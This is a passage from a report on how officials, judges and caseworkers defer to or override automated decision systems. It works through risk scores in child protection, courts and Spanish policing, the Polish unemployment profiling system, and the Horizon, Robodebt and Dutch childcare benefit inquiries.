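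The first analysis found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but the second, with the new data, found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think that either the tool or the workers can be called better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed the call workers and watched them use the score. The county had told the workers little about how the tool worked, so they formed their own theories of what raised or lowered the score. They weighed it against things it could not take into account, such as whether a caller might have a grudge against the parent. They also noticed that it predicted outcomes years ahead, whereas they wanted to know whether a child was safe now. Some felt pressure from the organisation over how often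 they disagreed with the score. The workers questioned the score and had reasons for doing so, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of commitment among people who work with scores.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection agency, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. It suggests that workers may have been relying on a general impression of Black families, and that a low score prompted them to compare the child with other low-risk children instead. The score could correct workers' judgement only if they were willing to let it change their minds, whereas the Allegheny result required workers who sometimes kept to their own judgement despite the score.

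### Judges and police who work around the score

The sociologist Angèle Christin observed American criminal courts that had bought risk-assessment software, and Sarah Brayne did fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department as it adopted predictive policing. They later compared their notes and found similar resistance in both places. Some judges and prosecutors left the score unread in the file. Some court staff adjusted the answers they entered until the score matched their own opinion of the defendant. Police officers disliked software that gave them information they thought they already had, and disliked it more when it let their managers track them.

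Christin and Brayne concluded that these tools move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation more than they remove it. A judge who openly rejects a score can explain why in court, but nobody will question the clerk who changed an answer on the form the day before.

Their fieldwork is good evidence that people do not give up their judgement simply because a computer offers an answer, but weaker evidence that they care about results. An officer who resents having his car tracked is protecting himself, and a judge who leaves the score unread may be defending her status or a prejudice. Resistance counts as commitment in Winograd's sense only if it has something to do with the person the decision affects.

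Some judges seem to use a score when it suits them. The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* reports on interviews by Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University, who had expected a simple opposition between judges and algorithms but found something more complicated. If the headline is fair, these judges make the decision themselves and then use the score to explain it. Bandura's theory predicts this selective use, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found something similar among their Dutch participants.

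Judges also differ greatly in how closely they follow risk tools. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found "tremendous variation" among individual judges in Kentucky and Virginia, so a defendant's chances depended partly on the judge as well as the score. The tools clearly recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but they had little effect on incarceration in either state.

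### The override button in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software took the answers to eight questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen after an interview. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. They had no right of appeal, although the counsellor could change the profile.

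Counsellors changed the computer-generated profile in 0.58% of cases, but 49.3% of them had done so at least once. About half the staff had apparently known how to override a profile, disagreed with one and been willing to act. The 0.58% figure alone would give the impression that staff accepted every profile the computer produced.

They rarely did it again, probably because of the procedure and their workload. The counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the program displayed a green warning that it recorded every change. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, and in December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, so writing a justification might take as long as seeing the next person.

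The counsellors seem to have followed the program without thinking highly of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, also found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards, with unreliable data, a misapplied psychometric model and a formula fitted to its designers' assumptions instead of the results of analysis.

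Counsellors could also influence the profile without recording an override. The form asked why a person had trouble finding work and offered 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors handled this differently. One ticked "too much competition" if a homeless man's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if he smelled. Others asked questions until they found a listed problem, such as ill health, that the man also had. Some decided that a homeless person belonged in the third profile and made sure he ended up there, whatever the program calculated.

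So the record of overrides misses much of the counsellors' judgement, some of which was unkind. The counsellors who steered homeless people into the third profile cut them off from most help, perhaps because they thought it would be wasted on them. In its training materials, the ministry even encouraged overrides based on suspicion, telling counsellors that they could change a profile when someone's attitude did not match his answers.

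Much research looks for the cause of over-reliance in the limits of human attention. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish algorithm, looks instead at the policy, the organisation, the workers' professional standing and the technology. The Polish figures support this approach. A text box, a warning and a queue kept counsellors from overriding the tool even when they already thought it useless and did not need to be taught about automation bias.

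### What an override rate can show

Officials and critics both like to quote override rates, but the same rate can come from very different behaviour, because it also depends on how often the program is wrong. Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and mistakenly changes 1% of the correct outputs would override about 50 decisions. With a better program that makes only 5 errors, the same reviewer would override about 14.

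| | Program with 50 errors | Program with 5 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors she corrects | 40 | 4 |
| Correct outputs she changes by mistake | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Override rate | About 5% | About 1.4% |
| Wrong decisions after her review | 19.5 | 10.95 |

Her override rate falls by almost three-quarters, although she is exactly as careful as before. In general, if *e* is the program's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes, the override rate is

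r = es + (1 − e)f

A low override rate *r* can mean that the reviewer misses most errors or that there are few to catch. A high rate isn't better evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who overrides 5% of cases at random has the same rate as the careful reviewer in the first column.

The last row of the table shows that more overrides can make decisions worse. With the better program, the careful reviewer raises the number of wrong decisions from 5 to about 11, because fewer than a third of her overrides are right. Something like this may happen in American bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. A judge may care very much about results and still be bad at predicting who will miss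 a court date.

An override rate becomes informative when we know something about the program's errors. A reviewer cannot correct more cases than she changes, so the share of errors she corrects, *s*, is at most the override rate divided by the error rate, *r*/*e*. Counsellors' recorded overrides changed 0.58% of the Polish program's decisions. If the program put 10% of people in the wrong profile, those overrides corrected at most 5.8% of the mistakes. Nobody knows the true error rate, and the counsellors who adjusted the answers may have corrected other mistakes. But the algorithm was so poor that the override rate is unlikely to have been low because there was little to correct.

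### Spain's risk scores

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, the police fill in a questionnaire, and a program called VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns a level of risk. The level determines what protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers left the automatic level unchanged 95% of the time, and inferred that they were letting the system decide for them.

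Eticas took the 95% figure from a 2014 publication and in places restated it as 95% of *officers*, which is a different claim. In Poland, counsellors left 99.4% of profiles unchanged, but only about half of the counsellors had never changed one. Spanish officials again gave a figure of about 95% in a New York Times investigation, which The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour had hardly changed in ten years, even though the ministry had revised the questionnaire, or people were repeating an old number.

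Even if the 5% override rate is accurate, it is consistent with either a vigilant police force or a negligent one. Suppose officers wrongly raise the risk level in 1% of the cases that VioGén rates correctly. A 5% override rate would then mean that officers catch about 81% of the program's underratings if it underrates the risk to 5% of women, but about 21% if it underrates the risk to 20%.

The deaths don't show which is closer to the truth. According to the Star's report, at least 247 women had been killed by current or former partners since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. Judges had reviewed 98 of these killings, and the program had rated 55 of those women (56%) at negligible or low risk. By Eticas's figures, about 87% of active cases in 2021 were at those two levels, so the program was apparently doing better than chance, although the periods and the groups of women don't match exactly.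 It still left many women who were about to die with little protection. A count of deaths can't show whether the officer knew something that should have led her to raise the risk level, which is the question for this report.

Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, keeps this rule and clearly authorises officers to raise the level whenever they judge it necessary because of signs that the form does not capture. An officer who sees such signs and does nothing therefore cannot say that the system left no alternative.

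But raising the risk level creates work. Each level brings compulsory protective measures, and the police must reassess a high-risk case within seven days, against 60 or 90 days for a low-risk one. Eticas also cites a report that officers relied on the automatic level more when the pandemic increased their workload. Under the protocol, officers who cannot provide the required protection should tell whoever controls the resources and record the problem in the system. This is roughly the route upwards that Davies thinks an accountability sink lacks, provided that someone responds.

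Criticism has continued under the new protocol. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the risk assessment because three of the last four women killed in the region had low-risk ratings (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to judge a system by, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the questionnaire missed the danger or an officer saw it and did not raise the rating.

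The Interior Ministry holds records that could help to answer this. It refused Eticas access to the data and then, in comments to the newspaper elDiario.es reproduced by the AI Incident Database, dismissed the audit for relying on only 31 interviews when the system had made more than five million assessments. The criticism is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if the ministry had shared its data. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*) that there were no good answers about how officers use the tool because nobody had done the studies. A useful study would compare how often officers override the score at police stations with similar cases, and check what happened to women whose risk level one officer would have raised and another would not.

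### Cover for Kentucky's judges

Overriding the system has drawbacks for Polish counsellors and Spanish police. A recommendation can also make following it less risky for decision-makers, because they can point to it if things go wrong. Kentucky provides the best evidence on this because it changed what judges saw without first taking away the score.

Kentucky has used scores to assess defendants before trial since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains. Under the version that took effect in March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. At first, judges saw the score and made up their own minds. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation, but only in cases below a cut-off score, according to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023). Because judges already had the scores, the economist Alex Albright could separate the effect of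 the recommendation from that of the risk information.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The effect was also large in earlier versions of the paper, with Albright estimating it at 50% in a March 2024 draft and 40% in another 2024 version.

Its cause is less certain. The 2024 versions describe the results as consistent with recommendations giving judges "reputational cover" for visible mistakes such as a violent rearrest. The April 2025 version describes a reduction in judges' liability. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's site is more cautious still, and says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". The idea that recommendations shield judges from blame is plausible. A judge may be criticised in the press if she releases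 a man who then attacks somebody, but nobody will ever know if she detains one who would have behaved himself. A judge who worries about this will detain too many people, and a recommendation to release is something she can cite if her decision is questioned.

This kind of cover differs from the kind Winograd feared, in which the benefits clerk uses the system to excuse a refusal she knows is wrong. A Kentucky judge might use it to do what she already thought was right but had been too frightened to do, which could bring her decisions closer to her own view of a good result. Whether the results actually improved depends on what the released defendants did. A recommendation to detain would give the same protection to a judge who locked up someone harmless.

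Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a statement of the state's new policy and complied out of respect for it, as Weber's official would. Comparing judges with different amounts to lose could distinguish the two explanations. If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, the effect should be largest among judges who face an election soon and in the kinds of case that newspapers report. Judges who defer to policy should respond about equally regardless of public scrutiny.

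Albright and the American Constitution Society may have measured different things, which would explain why Albright found a large effect and the Society found that the tools barely affected incarceration. Albright's effect concerns the kind of bail that judges set, and it applies to marginal cases, which could be a small share of the total. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. Some of those people would presumably have posted bail and been released anyway, so bail could become more lenient without greatly reducing the number of people in jail.

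In slides on the research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A lenient recommendation gave judges the same official cover for releasing a Black defendant as for releasing a white one. Judges apparently wanted that cover less often for Black defendants, or thought it would protect them less if the defendant was arrested again.

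## Public inquiries into Horizon, Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits

Researchers who study offices see only what managers and staff agree to show them. A public inquiry can make people testify under oath and hand over their emails, but governments usually set one up only after something has gone badly wrong. Inquiries in three countries have examined organisations that demanded money from thousands of people who owed nothing, or owed far less. In Britain, accounting software reported losses that had never happened. In Australia, software accurately applied an unlawful method of calculation. In the Netherlands, officials and judges read a law so harshly that parents could lose a year's childcare allowance over a small unpaid bill, and they could have applied that reading without software.

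### How Horizon's shortfalls became debts

Postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses, often from a counter in a village shop, under contract to the state-owned Post Office. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and worked out how much cash the branch should hold. If the postmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall.

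A shortfall shown by Horizon could mean theft, a mistake at the counter or a fault in the software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found, in the first volume of its report, that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses and gains that were not real.

Postmasters' contracts made them liable for losses that they caused by carelessness or error. In practice the Post Office held them liable for almost any shortfall, as Mr Justice Fraser explained in a 2019 judgment on a claim by about 555 postmasters. Horizon had no on-screen option for disputing a figure, so postmasters who objected had to telephone a helpline. To start the next accounting period, they had to pay the difference or accept it as a debt. Some entered a cash total that matched Horizon's so that they could open in the morning, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

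### Calls to the helpline

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry describes the case of Geoffrey Pound, who ran the post office in Lynmouth, Devon. He contacted the helpline two or three times a week, and staff sometimes told him that the discrepancies would resolve themselves and sometimes told him to "make them good". In December 2007 an auditor found a shortfall of about £3,000, which Pound had already reported. He told an investigator by phone that he could not afford to pay it. The Post Office suspended him, did not investigate further and later ended his contract, and he lost his shop and his home.

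Jacqueline McDonald, a postmistress near Banbury, made 256 calls to the helpline about transactions and balancing just before her 2008 audit. She says she got no meaningful help. The Post Office demanded more than £93,000 from her and then prosecuted her. She admitted false accounting and later, on her barrister's advice, theft. A judge sentenced her to 18 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

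Many postmasters said helpline staff made them feel they were the only ones with a problem. Maureen McKelvey, who reported shortfalls from her Omagh branch most weeks, "didn't believe them for one minute". We do not yet know why staff told people this. A call handler who had just spoken to another postmaster with the same problem would have known it was false, but one who took few such calls, or worked from a script, might have believed it.

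The 256 calls do not prove much by themselves, because a sceptical manager could conclude from them that McDonald was bad at bookkeeping. Comparing calls from different branches could have shown whether the bookkeeper or the program was at fault. No single call handler could make that comparison, but somebody at the Post Office could have. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the rollout was over, and members of parliament later took up their complaints. The Post Office was in the same position as Sam, the clerk who notices a pattern of late letters and would rather not ask about it, but it had far more than five suspicious cases.

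### From debt to prosecution

Christopher Trousdale became postmaster of a Yorkshire village at 19. He told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that he expected the auditors who came in September 2003 to find a shortfall, and was "hopeful that they would be able to correct the system errors". But the auditors were there to find a loss, and they found £7,846.34 missing. Investigators interviewed him at home that day, and the Post Office suspended him.

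Deirdre Connolly, in Northern Ireland, remembers a screen showing a shortfall of £16,592 and says she had no chance to check the auditor's calculation. At a later meeting, someone accused her of stealing the money and giving it to paramilitaries. She and her husband borrowed about £14,000 from their families to pay the Post Office.

In England and Wales, the Post Office brought its own prosecutions until autumn 2013, so one organisation was the creditor, the investigator and the prosecutor. It often charged people with both theft and false accounting. Their lawyers would have told them that a conviction for theft probably meant prison, and that a guilty plea to false accounting probably did not. Many took the plea, so no court had to decide whether the money had ever been missing. Those who fought the case also faced a legal presumption that computers work properly.

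Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. He received evidence of another 50 to 60 who were prosecuted but not convicted. Avoiding conviction did not always end the demands for money. The Post Office was still not ready for Susan Hazzleton's trial eighteen months after suspending her, and the case collapsed. The Post Office then demanded £1,800 from her, and dropped the demand only after she disputed it on her solicitor's advice.

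At each of these steps, people accepted the figure from the step before without checking it. The auditor compared the cash with Horizon's total. The investigator assumed that money was missing and asked where it had gone. The barrister advised on the likely sentence. The convictions could then be used as evidence that Horizon was reliable. After a jury convicted the postmistress Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

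The lawyer in that email wanted people to go on believing in Horizon, so he does not fit Winograd's description of someone committed only to procedure. He is closer to Milgram's participants, who, in Haslam and Reicher's view, were willing to hurt a stranger because they thought the cause was worth it.

### What Post Office staff said, and what the inquiry has found so far

Stephen Bradshaw, a Post Office investigator, signed a witness statement in 2012 declaring the organisation's complete confidence in Horizon. In January 2024, he told the inquiry that lawyers had supplied the wording, that he was not technically minded and that nobody had given him a reason to doubt the system. Paula Vennells, the former chief executive, said four months later that she had been too trusting and that colleagues had not told her things she should have known.

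Both of them claimed that it was somebody else's job to know whether the computer was right, and each could point to someone different. Strictly speaking, this is not the system defence, because neither claimed that the computer had made the decisions. It is a plea of ignorance, so by Luban, Strudler and Wasserman's argument its worth depends on whether they had a duty to find out. Bradshaw's plea looks weak on that test, because finding out is an investigator's job. He could have asked Fujitsu whether other branches had reported similar losses without understanding the software.

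Williams has published one of six planned volumes, which concentrates on the harm to postmasters and their compensation. He has already concluded that "a number of senior, and not so senior" Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon could produce false losses. Many witnesses were reluctant to accept this. He also found that for all practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", and he called the behaviour of some individuals, and of the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions, wholly unacceptable.

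Williams has not yet said who these employees were. "Knew or should have known" covers both a manager who lied and one who never asked, and the two do not deserve the same blame. Williams has promised the supporting evidence in later volumes, but even then the law on inquiries forbids him from ruling on anyone's criminal or civil liability.

Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes were some months away. He had started sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intends to criticise, and he may change or remove a criticism after they reply. The police are moving even more slowly. Rowe reports for the radio station LBC, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, that officers have interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution and are still preparing files for prosecutors,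 who will decide whether to charge anyone.

Compensation has gone much further. The government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Taxpayers have therefore paid for much of the harm before any investigator, lawyer or manager has answered for it in a criminal court. Nissenbaum was worried about this distinction between paying for harm and being answerable for it.

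### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that Australia's welfare agency, now called Services Australia, used to find and recover overpaid benefits. The agency dates the programme from a pilot in early 2015 to late 2019 and lists four versions with different names. The programme compared the income people reported while on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office.

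People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings, but an employer might report only a total for the year. To compare the two sets of records, the agency divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

Priya, a hypothetical worker, earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. Averaging turns this into A$500 in each of 26 fortnights.

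| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Priya earned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Income she seems to have hidden from the agency | None, as she was not claiming | A$500 per fortnight |

Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 a fortnight would have reduced each of her 13 payments by A$200, so the agency decides that she owes A$2,600. She actually owes nothing, because the debt came entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. Her fortnightly reports, her employer's annual report and the arithmetic were all correct.

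Some people do earn a steady wage, but The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. It is a particular problem for students, because the Australian tax year runs from July to June and cuts across the academic year. Averaging makes a student who works all summer and claims support during term look like someone hiding a steady wage. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Robodebt Royal Commission, said in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought that "they can't possibly have done that".

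The agency gave people a chance to explain the difference online. According to a Royal Commission passage reproduced in barnoldlaw (2023), the system averaged the income of people who did not respond, people whose details did not explain the discrepancy, and anyone who agreed with the employer's figure. Priya earned A$13,000, so she would have agreed with the figure, and that honest answer would have created the debt.

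Before Robodebt, compliance officers had often checked a discrepancy by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt left benefit recipients to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. Officers therefore did much less of the investigating that might have shown them Priya had been unemployed for half the year.

### Who knew that averaging might be unlawful

Some staff did notice what was going wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worked it out from individual files and wrote to senior managers in 2017 that the department was in effect stealing from the people it served. Like Tess, she understood the problem but had no authority to stop it. Her managers had that authority, and they knew about the problem once she wrote to them, but her warning changed nothing.

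People who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions that rejected income averaging, all from the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The government did not appeal to the second tier, where a ruling against it would have been public and harder to ignore. It accepted each loss and kept averaging everyone else's income. This looks like one of Davies's accountability sinks, except that the information did reach the organisation. Its lawyers read the decisions, and they or their superiors chose not to treat them as a reason to stop.

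The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that the legal doubts predated the scheme. Late in 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, received a briefing that said the proposal would need a change in the law, but the version put to cabinet the next month said no change was needed.

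Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask the obvious question of why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding, saying he had been entitled to rely on his officials. Holmes was harsher about Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that made the payments. She found that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and kept silent because she knew that the minister wanted the scheme and that the promised savings depended on averaging.

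In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department left the advice as a draft, which let officials say they had not received the lawyers' final view for as long as they did not ask for it. This is similar to Luban's description of defence lawyers who are careful not to hear a confession, except that the department had already received the advice. The scheme ran for more than another year and stopped only after Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued, brought a test case in the Federal Court, which the government conceded in November 2019. By then the agency had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

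People can defend themselves with "that's what the system says" only if they could reasonably have mistaken the system for an authority. A call-centre worker who read out a Robodebt debt from her screen in 2017 could say she believed it, since the letter came from a government agency that presumably employed lawyers, but officials who had read the lawyers' advice could not. Both groups may have used much the same words. However, frontline staff had little power to change the method and often did not know it was unlawful, while some of those who could have changed it knew about the legal doubts and said nothing.

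### Proceedings against Robodebt officials

Holmes recommended civil and criminal referrals in a chapter that the government kept sealed (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The heads of several agencies received the relevant parts. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The commission could not punish those who had already left.

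The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people whom Holmes had referred to it, then reversed its decision. Its deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, later wrote a 445-page report. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece highly critical of Kilgour, claims that the scenarios described in press coverage of the report "all but exonerated" Morrison and Campbell. It objects especially to her questioning 39 witnesses, including the six, in private. She had decided that the case lacked the exceptional circumstances the law requires for a public hearing.

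Holmes and the anti-corruption body could accept the same facts and still reach different conclusions. Failing to ask an obvious question is a serious fault in a minister, but it is not necessarily corrupt. Corruption usually involves dishonesty or a deliberate abuse of office, so pleading ignorance or misplaced trust is a much better defence against an accusation of corruption than against one of incompetence. Private hearings make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the investigators should have believed the plea.

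### The Dutch childcare allowance

A benefits office within the Dutch tax authority pays an allowance towards working parents' childcare bills, usually in advance. The parent pays the rest, known as her own contribution, and the office can later ask her to prove that she paid it.

Suppose that a year's childcare costs €12,000. The parent receives an allowance of €10,000 and should contribute €2,000, but she pays only €1,500. One way to deal with the missing €500 is to reduce the allowance in proportion. She and the state together paid €11,500 of the €12,000, so she keeps

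€10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000 ≈ €9,583

and repays about €417. For years, the benefits office took another view, that a parent who had not paid her full contribution had no right to any allowance. On that reading she had to repay the whole €10,000, which is 20 times the amount she failed to pay. A parent who had paid everything but could not produce the receipts might face the same demand. If officials also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused her a payment plan that she could afford.

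Many of these officials believed, or at least said, that the law left them no choice, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, repeatedly agreed. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the office could set the allowance in proportion to what the parent had paid. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime. The same provisions had always allowed the milder reading, so for years officials and judges had enforced one interpretation as though the statute required it.

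A parliamentary committee under Chris van Dam heard evidence from officials and ministers in 2020. Senior officials said that the law and the court's rulings had bound them. Ministers said that officials had not told them how bad things were. The court later said it had thought the legislation required the strict reading. So the officials relied on the judges, who had been upholding an interpretation that the officials themselves put forward and defended in court. A parent who wanted the rule reconsidered could go back and forth between them for years. The "system" that everyone deferred to was a line of precedent, and it worked as an accountability sink, though nobody seems to have designed it that way.

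As in Australia, an insider had objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, concluded in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents whose allowances it had stopped, and that it should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Some lower-court judges also had doubts about the strict reading of the law. A review that the district courts published in 2021 concluded that judges had followed the Council of State for too long.

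The judges' conduct is especially hard to explain by a lack of authority. A benefits clerk may have no power to depart from the rule, but a judge's job is to decide what the rule is. The judges also had time, independence, legal training and the parent's file. They appear not to have believed that a fair outcome was part of the question, which is close to the pure form of the rule-application view. Another possible explanation is that lower-court judges expected the higher court to overturn them and thought a lenient judgment would only raise a parent's hopes. They would then resemble the clerk who fears that her supervisor will reverse her decision.

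In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), Van Dam's committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. In 2024, a larger parliamentary inquiry reached a similar verdict on all three branches of government. Neither inquiry said much about what individual officials deserved.

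The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to victory in the election two months later and formed another government. This supports Thompson's remark that leaders who take responsibility seldom suffer much for it. Also in January, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, because the state was immune and they saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime.

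The benefits office used a learned model, with nationality among its inputs, to pick out applications for checking, but the legal reading, not the model, turned a missing €500 into a debt of €10,000. The Dutch affair supports Winograd's point that a clerk behaves the same way with a manual as with a program. The Australian evidence supports it too, because the first version of Robodebt was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" and averaging was older than the scheme. Software may have mattered most for scale. An officer with a calculator can average one person's income wrongly in a few minutes, but she would need a long career to do it to 400,000 people, and she would probably meet someone like Priya during it.

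### The limits of inquiry evidence

Governments do not hold inquiries into schemes that a lawyer stopped in time. If Australian officials had acted on the legal advice of 2014, Robodebt's income averaging would have remained a proposal, and nobody would have studied the people who stopped it. Inquiries therefore give us many examples of staff who deferred to a system before a disaster, but almost none of staff who deferred without causing harm or who objected successfully.

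This matters because deference may be nearly universal. Imagine that staff usually defer to the system in 90% of large agencies, and that this has no effect at all on whether an agency causes a disaster. If three agencies cause disasters by bad luck, the chance that staff deferred in all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

or nearly three in four. Finding deference in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands is therefore what we would expect whether or not it causes harm. The inquiries can trace how deference helped a particular error to spread, step by step, and that is good evidence about those errors. It does not tell us how much more often errors spread in offices where people defer. For that, somebody would have to compare the Post Office with similar organisations whose accounting software also had faults and whose staff took the complaints seriously.

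More witnesses would not solve this problem. The Horizon inquiry heard 298 over 226 days, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*, but all of them testified about the same disaster.

Witnesses also have reasons to blame the system or to say that nobody told them. A former investigator who gives evidence in London knows that the police are reading the transcript. Saying "I trusted the computer" is embarrassing, but saying "I suspected that she was innocent" could lead to a prosecution. We learn very little from such evidence about whether witnesses felt responsible, because lawyers would give the same advice to someone who had felt guilty for 15 years and someone who had never thought about it.

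Postmasters had their own reasons to remember events in a certain way, and Williams treated their evidence carefully. He has not yet made findings on what happened in each audit or interview, and the Post Office, for what he called good reasons, did not challenge their evidence about the effects on their lives. He chose his 17 illustrative cases from more than 200 statements to show the most severe suffering, so they cannot show how the helpline treated a typical caller. The existence of false shortfalls is much better established, because technical evidence and Fraser's judgment support it and the Post Office and Fujitsu now accept it.

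What people wrote at the time is usually better evidence than what they say years later. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said it had so little direct evidence of what happened that it had to refer at length to emails, briefs and other documents. Taylor's warning and Palmen's memo are valuable because they were written before the inquiries existed, so neither could have been written to impress one. Each document also shows what the writer's superiors could have known and when.

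Documents can mislead too. A commissioner who knows the outcome will pick out the one email that predicted it, but the official who received it may have had 80 others that morning, several of them predicting disasters that never happened. People who see trouble coming may also stop writing things down, or leave their lawyers' advice in draft. The officials who are best at avoiding responsibility leave the fewest records, so an inquiry that relies on documents will tend to judge them less harshly than colleagues who recorded their doubts and then gave in.

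## Two Australian cases in which software removed the worker's decision

The big scandals involved many people who could have asked more questions. Two later Australian cases raise a narrower issue, because in each, software made a decision that an official might otherwise have made. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on both. His August 2025 report was about unemployed people who lost their benefits, and his October 2026 report was about older people who needed care at home.

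### A new discretion and an old program

Australians on unemployment benefits have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the government has enforced these since 2018. People who miss an obligation without a valid reason collect demerits, and those with enough enter a penalty zone. There, a first failure costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, they lose the benefit and have to wait four weeks and apply again. Most recipients get between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, which is below one estimate of the poverty line.

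The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency behind Robodebt, applies it. When someone in the penalty zone failed for the third time, a Services Australia official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse, such as illness or domestic violence. If the official decided there was none, she recorded the failure and the program cancelled the person's payment. Under the law, the decision-maker "must" cancel it, so the program did what the law required.

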